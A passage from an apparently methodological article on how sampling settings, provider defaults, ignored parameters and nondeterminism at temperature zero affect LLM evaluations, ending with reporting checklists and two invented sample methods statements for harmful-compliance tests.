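| Later Gemini generations | Error, according to Google's announcement |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Supported only with reasoning effort at "none" |

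Google has also stopped accepting requests that fill in the start of the model's reply. Ansari's study of random numbers used that technique to make tuned models answer straight away.

Evaluators can still choose the prompt, the reasoning effort, the length limit and the number of replies. But effort levels aren't a fixed scale, and Anthropic changed the number of tokens each one corresponds to between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5. Only Opus 5 reasons by default, so a script that leaves out the reasoning setting would compare Opus 5 with reasoning to Opus 4.7 without it.

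According to Aboulalaâ, withdrawing these controls makes the sampling method part of the model, tuned together with its post-training. This is a reasonable view of a product, and it suggests that the default is the right setting to test. But without the controls, outside evaluators can't be sure they are measuring the learned distribution unless the developer runs the test or gives them special access.

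### When an interface ignores a setting

An error stops an evaluation, but an ignored setting lets it finish with misleading results. Suppose an evaluator tests Gemini 3.6 Flash at T = 0, 0.5 and 1. All three runs use the default, so their results agree apart from sampling noise, and the evaluator concludes that temperature has no effect on this model.

Upgrading to a new model can cause a similar mistake. Suppose a script requests T = 0, and the older model had a 30% learned probability of giving a harmful one-word answer instead of a harmless one. Greedy decoding would have given the harmful answer 0% of the time. If the new model has the same learned probabilities but its interface ignores the requested temperature, the rate rises to about 30%. The evaluator would probably attribute the increase to the new model instead of the change in settings.

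Intermediary services make this harder to notice. OpenRouter passes requests to many providers through a single interface. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, a request to Claude Opus 4.7 with a custom temperature succeeds, but the temperature has no effect. The same request would return an error if sent directly to Anthropic. OpenRouter also ignores its usual reasoning-effort field for this model and controls effort through a field called "verbosity". An evaluator who varied the usual field would wrongly conclude that effort made no difference.

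*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) handles uncertainty about the applied temperature well. The study requested T = 0.5 for every model, but disclosed that Kimi K2.5's developer lists the model's temperature as fixed and that the intermediary doesn't report the value it applied.

Ignored settings can also change what a measurement means. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models a graduate economics exam several times and requested T = 0 on every call. OpenAI's reasoning models don't support the setting, and according to DeepSeek's documentation, it has no effect on the company's reasoning model. As the paper points out, changes in a model's answers between runs come from the small amount of randomness that remains at T = 0 if the setting worked, and from ordinary sampling at the provider's default if it didn't. A ranking of all the models by consistency would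 mix these two sources of variation.

### What a provider default may include

Aboulalaâ reports that the programming interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all default to T = 1. They may also truncate, so the default temperature doesn't guarantee sampling from the learned distribution. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* lists a default top-p of 0.95 and top-k of 64. As shown earlier, that top-p can remove a 4% answer from a two-way choice. An evaluator can't turn the truncation off, and couldn't tell even from a million replies whether the missing answer's learned probability was 4% or zero.

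An evaluator can sometimes rule out a particular truncation setting. If a question has only two possible answers, each one token long, and the rarer one appears in 2% of replies, top-p can't be set to 0.95. This works only with reasoning off, because otherwise the rarer answer could come from replies whose reasoning made it likely. If the rarer answer never appears, the test is inconclusive.

When an interface accepts settings, an evaluator can check the documented defaults by sending them explicitly. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), a study of models as survey respondents, did this for a Gemini Flash-Lite model. The study's two main measures changed by at most 0.006, about as much as between two runs with identical settings. For its temperature tests, the study set top-p to 1 but left the model's default top-k in place, and reported this remaining truncation.

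Results obtained with undisclosed default sampling settings describe the deployed system, but their cause may be impossible to identify. Żatuchin (2026), in *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, asked six models 200 times each for six random numbers from 1 to 49, without sending a temperature or top-p. GPT-5.6 Luna gave only eight different sets, and one set made up 50.5% of its answers. With nearly 14 million possible sets, a fair lottery would have about a 0.14% chance of repeating any set in 200 draws.

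The models clearly don't choose uniformly, but the low variety could come from the learned probabilities, the sampling settings or a provider that stores replies and reuses them for identical prompts. Żatuchin acknowledges that the study didn't check for stored replies. Stored replies would be a serious problem for any evaluation based on repeated sampling, because 200 copies of the same stored reply contain no more information than one.

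Aboulalaâ notes that the sampling settings of the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps are undisclosed, so a test through the programming interface may not reproduce what people see in the apps.

### Open models and the software around them

With an open model, the evaluator can choose every sampling setting, but several layers of software may supply values for any left out. vLLM applies no truncation by default, while llama.cpp's server applies three kinds. Evaluation programs such as lm-evaluation-harness and Inspect, which send the questions and score the replies, can also send their own settings. The safest approach is to set every value explicitly and save the request that reaches the model server.

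An evaluation report should state more than the temperature. Roush and colleagues report that changing only the sampling method, with the temperature fixed, took one model from resolving 62% of issues to resolving none. They note that most such differences don't show up in benchmarks run only at T = 1. They recommend publishing the full sampler configuration, including the order of its steps.

That configuration should include any repetition penalties, which lower the scores of tokens that have already appeared. Evaluators who want the learned distribution should turn these penalties off. Evaluators should also record the numerical precision of the model's parameters, because compressing a model to fewer bits changes the logits, and no sampling setting can undo that.

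Developers of open models often recommend settings. According to Aboulalaâ, DeepSeek recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to avoid endless repetition and incoherence. DeepSeek uses 0.6 in its own web interface and reports a top-p of 0.95. These settings help reproduce the product but will hide rare answers.

### Why T = 0 does not guarantee identical replies

In theory, greedy decoding (T = 0) always gives the same reply to the same prompt. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested this by giving Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at T = 0. There were 80 different replies, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

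All the replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included the physicist's date of birth. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and the other eight with "New York City". The replies diverged further after that.

The differences begin with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a total. In one of the article's examples, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10^20 from itself before adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

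Thinking Machines Lab found that the order in which a graphics processor's parallel units finish isn't the main reason answers vary at temperature zero, although people often blame it. The lab repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor and got exactly the same result every time.

The order of additions changes because a server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the software divides up the calculation differently for batches of different sizes. This slightly changes the rounding, and therefore the logits. The batch size depends on how many other people are using the server, which an evaluator can't see or control. If the top two tokens are almost tied, the change can reverse their order, and the model then generates every later token from a different preceding text.

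Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of additions, and all 1,000 replies were then identical. The fix made the software slower. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the fix, after some optimisation, and 26 seconds without it.

*Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* (Messina and Scotta, 2026) proposes the term "background temperature" for the randomness that remains at T = 0. The name fits the earlier description of temperature as noise added to the logits, since rounding also adds a little noise. But this noise is a poor guide to the learned distribution. The 992-to-8 split reflects how often rounding put each token ahead, and the model's own probabilities for the two were probably almost equal.

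Variation at T = 0 also makes it harder to test whether a provider ignores the temperature. *Wrong and More Confident* checked DeepSeek's claim that its R1 model does so by sending the model a reasoning prompt twice with T = 0. Two calls can confirm that the setting causes no error, but they are weak evidence that it has no effect, because replies can differ even when the provider applies T = 0. In the Feynman experiment, where T really was 0, two randomly chosen replies would have differed more than 92% of the time.

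A question with a short answer makes a better test, if the answers vary at the default settings. Suppose a model normally says "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. If the provider ignores a request for T = 0, the chance of getting the same answer 20 times in a row is about one in 27,000. Detecting whether a request for T = 0.5 works is much harder, because that setting would raise the share of "yes" only from 60% to 69%. An evaluator would need around 420 replies at each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

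Besides rounding, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) list other remaining sources of variation in *Randomness In Large Language Models*, including silent model updates and expert routing, in which a model uses only some of its parts for each token. They conclude that exact reproduction is generally impossible through a closed model's interface. Running an open model locally gives more control, but the result still depends on the hardware and software.

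An open model can behave differently on different hosts, even at T = 0. Higton, Tucker and Barrie used OpenRouter to classify sentences from British political manifestos 100 times each, with eight models on 33 hosting services. They also ran five model configurations on their own hardware, for about a million classifications in total. They concluded that open weights and T = 0 are not enough to make results reproducible when an intermediary sends requests to different hosts. Evaluators should fix the host if they can, and report which one they used.

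### One common temperature or each model's own?

Evaluators who compare models have to decide whether to use the same temperature for all of them or the settings that each developer recommends.

Evaluators should sample all models at the same temperature so that differences in settings aren't mistaken for differences between models. Suppose two models have each learned a 10% probability of giving a harmful one-word answer instead of a harmless one. If one developer recommends T = 1 and the other T = 0.6, and each model is tested at its recommended temperature, the observed rates will be 10% and 2.5%. The second model will look four times as safe, although both learned the same probabilities. A developer could also improve its safety results just by recommending a lower temperature.

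But a common temperature can make some models loop, and no single value fits both Google's recommendation of 1.0 for Gemini 3 and DeepSeek's of 0.5 to 0.7. Users are also more likely to run a model at its recommended settings than at a value chosen to make a benchmark uniform.

Evaluators can resolve much of this disagreement by deciding which of the three quantities described earlier to measure. The fourfold difference in the example reflects what users will see, but it is misleading about what the models learned. An evaluator comparing best attainable performance should search equally hard for each model's best settings.

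| What the evaluator wants to know | Open model | Closed model with no sampling controls |
|---|---|---|
| Learned distribution | T = 1, with truncation and penalties off | Not measurable unless the provider confirms that its default is the same |
| Behaviour as deployed | The product's settings, or several likely ones if anyone can download the model | The provider default, at the reasoning effort the product uses |
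| Best attainable performance | The best result from a search over temperature, truncation and effort | The best result from a search over effort and prompts |

The choice remains difficult for a general leaderboard whose readers want different things. The best solution is probably to run open models twice, at T = 1 and at their recommended settings, and to report whether the ranking changes.

Evaluators can usually run closed models only at their default settings. If a provider publishes those defaults, the evaluator can use them for the open models too. For a comparison with Gemini 3.6 Flash, that would mean T = 1, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 64. The documented settings would then match, although the order in which they are applied might still differ.

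### What reporting standards ask for

Many published evaluations omit these details. *ReproEvalCard* (Pattnayak and Bhatia, 2026) examined 55 papers from 2022 to 2025 on systems that chain several language-model steps. Controls on randomness were missing from 75% of the papers.

Several groups have proposed reporting standards. In July 2026 Coqueret and colleagues proposed one for articles and replication packages (the data and code that accompany a study), with guidance for authors and the journal editors who check the packages. They mainly recommended treating a model's output as a draw from a distribution. To illustrate why, they classified the sentiment of company filings and traced how variation in the output affected later regression results. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues wrote *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*.

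*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a standard for software engineering, requires the following:

- the model's name, version and provider
- the temperature and any other settings that may affect the output
- the exact prompts, the date and time, and the random seed if the interface supports one
- the versions of the benchmark and the software tools
- a measure of how much the results vary, such as the standard deviation

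*Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) calls for similar information and for repeated runs, with the number based on how uncertain the results are. It recommends that a replication's estimates fall within margins set in advance, for example within two standard deviations of the original average, and doesn't require identical outputs.

This is a sensible change of goal, but the two-standard-deviation example makes noisy studies easier to replicate. If scores had a standard deviation of 3 points between runs, a new score 5 points away would count as a success. If a low temperature reduced the standard deviation to 0.1 points, a difference of 0.3 would count as a failure. A fixed margin, based on how large a difference would matter, avoids this problem.

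These standards ask for the temperature, but an evaluator could meet that requirement by reporting a value that the provider ignored. Reports should therefore give both the temperature the evaluator requested and the one the provider applied, or state that the applied value is unknown.

A complete list of settings also can't make up for too few replies. *Separating Engineering Reasoning from DEXPI Serialization in LLM-Based Greenfield Surface-Process Design* (2026), a study of AI-designed gas storage plants, lists its settings, from the model version to the repetition penalty, and notes that its random seed doesn't guarantee identical output. But it used only one reply for each combination of case and method, so readers can't tell how much the results would vary from one reply to the next.

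### A checklist for evaluators

The table lists what a report needs for readers to interpret an answer frequency or a score.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, the identifier requested and the one returned, and the numerical precision if known |
| Access | Provider or host, any intermediary, and the software version for a local model |
| Date | Date and time of the calls |
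| Temperature | The value requested and the value applied, or "unknown" |
| Truncation | Top-p, top-k, min-p and their order, or "unknown" |
| Reasoning effort | The level, and whether reasoning was on |
| Length limit | The limit, and the share of replies that reached it |
| Prompts and draws | Exact prompts, number of replies to each, and how many calls failed |
| Grader | Model, version, prompt and settings, and the result of any human check |
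| Uncertainty | A confidence interval, and whether it applies to the same questions or to new ones |

The date matters because a provider can change a model without changing its name. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) point out in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* that a service can appear to work normally while updates to its parameters, software or hardware change its behaviour. The returned identifier doesn't always show which version was used. In Żatuchin's otherwise careful record, the requested and returned names for one model were both "mistral-large-latest".

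Length limits can bias a comparison between methods. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), which evaluates AI-written disaster reports, found in a trial that a limit of 32,000 tokens cut off 25% of the calls for one method but 8% for another. Raising the limit to 48,000 reduced the share cut off across all calls to 1%. The study also lists the settings for each role a model played, including the graders, and enters "default / unsent" where no temperature was sent, which is much more informative than a blank entry.

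### Two sample methods statements

The following statements describe invented evaluations of how often a model complies with a harmful request. In the first, the evaluator wants to estimate an open model's learned distribution.

> We ran Model A, version 2.1, at 16-bit precision on our own server, using vLLM version X. We set T = 1 and top-p = 1, and turned off top-k, min-p and all penalties. We confirmed these values in the server log. The model has no reasoning mode. On 5 November 2026 we drew 2,000 replies to the prompt in the appendix, with a limit of 2,000 tokens, which no reply reached. Model C, version 1.0, graded each reply once at T = 0, using the grading prompt in the appendix. Two people checked every reply that Model C flagged and 200 that it did not, and agreed with its verdict on each reply they checked. Model A complied in 14 replies, or 0.70% (95% Wilson interval: 0.42% to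 1.17%). The interval applies only to this prompt.

The second is for a closed model whose provider doesn't allow custom sampling settings. It can estimate only the behaviour of the deployed system.

> We sent 1,000 requests to Model B directly through its provider's interface on 5 November 2026, between 09:00 and 11:00 UTC. We requested the identifier "model-b-1", and every response returned it. The provider does not accept a custom temperature, top-p or top-k, so we sent none. Its documentation gives a default temperature of 1 but no truncation settings, so we record truncation as unknown. We set reasoning effort to "high" and the length limit to 64,000 tokens. No call failed, and no reply reached the limit. We used the same prompt, grader and grader settings as for Model A, and two people checked 200 of the verdicts. No reply complied (95% Wilson interval 0% to 0.38%). This result applies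 to the provider's settings on that date. Truncation may have removed compliant replies, so the interval does not apply to the model's learned distribution.
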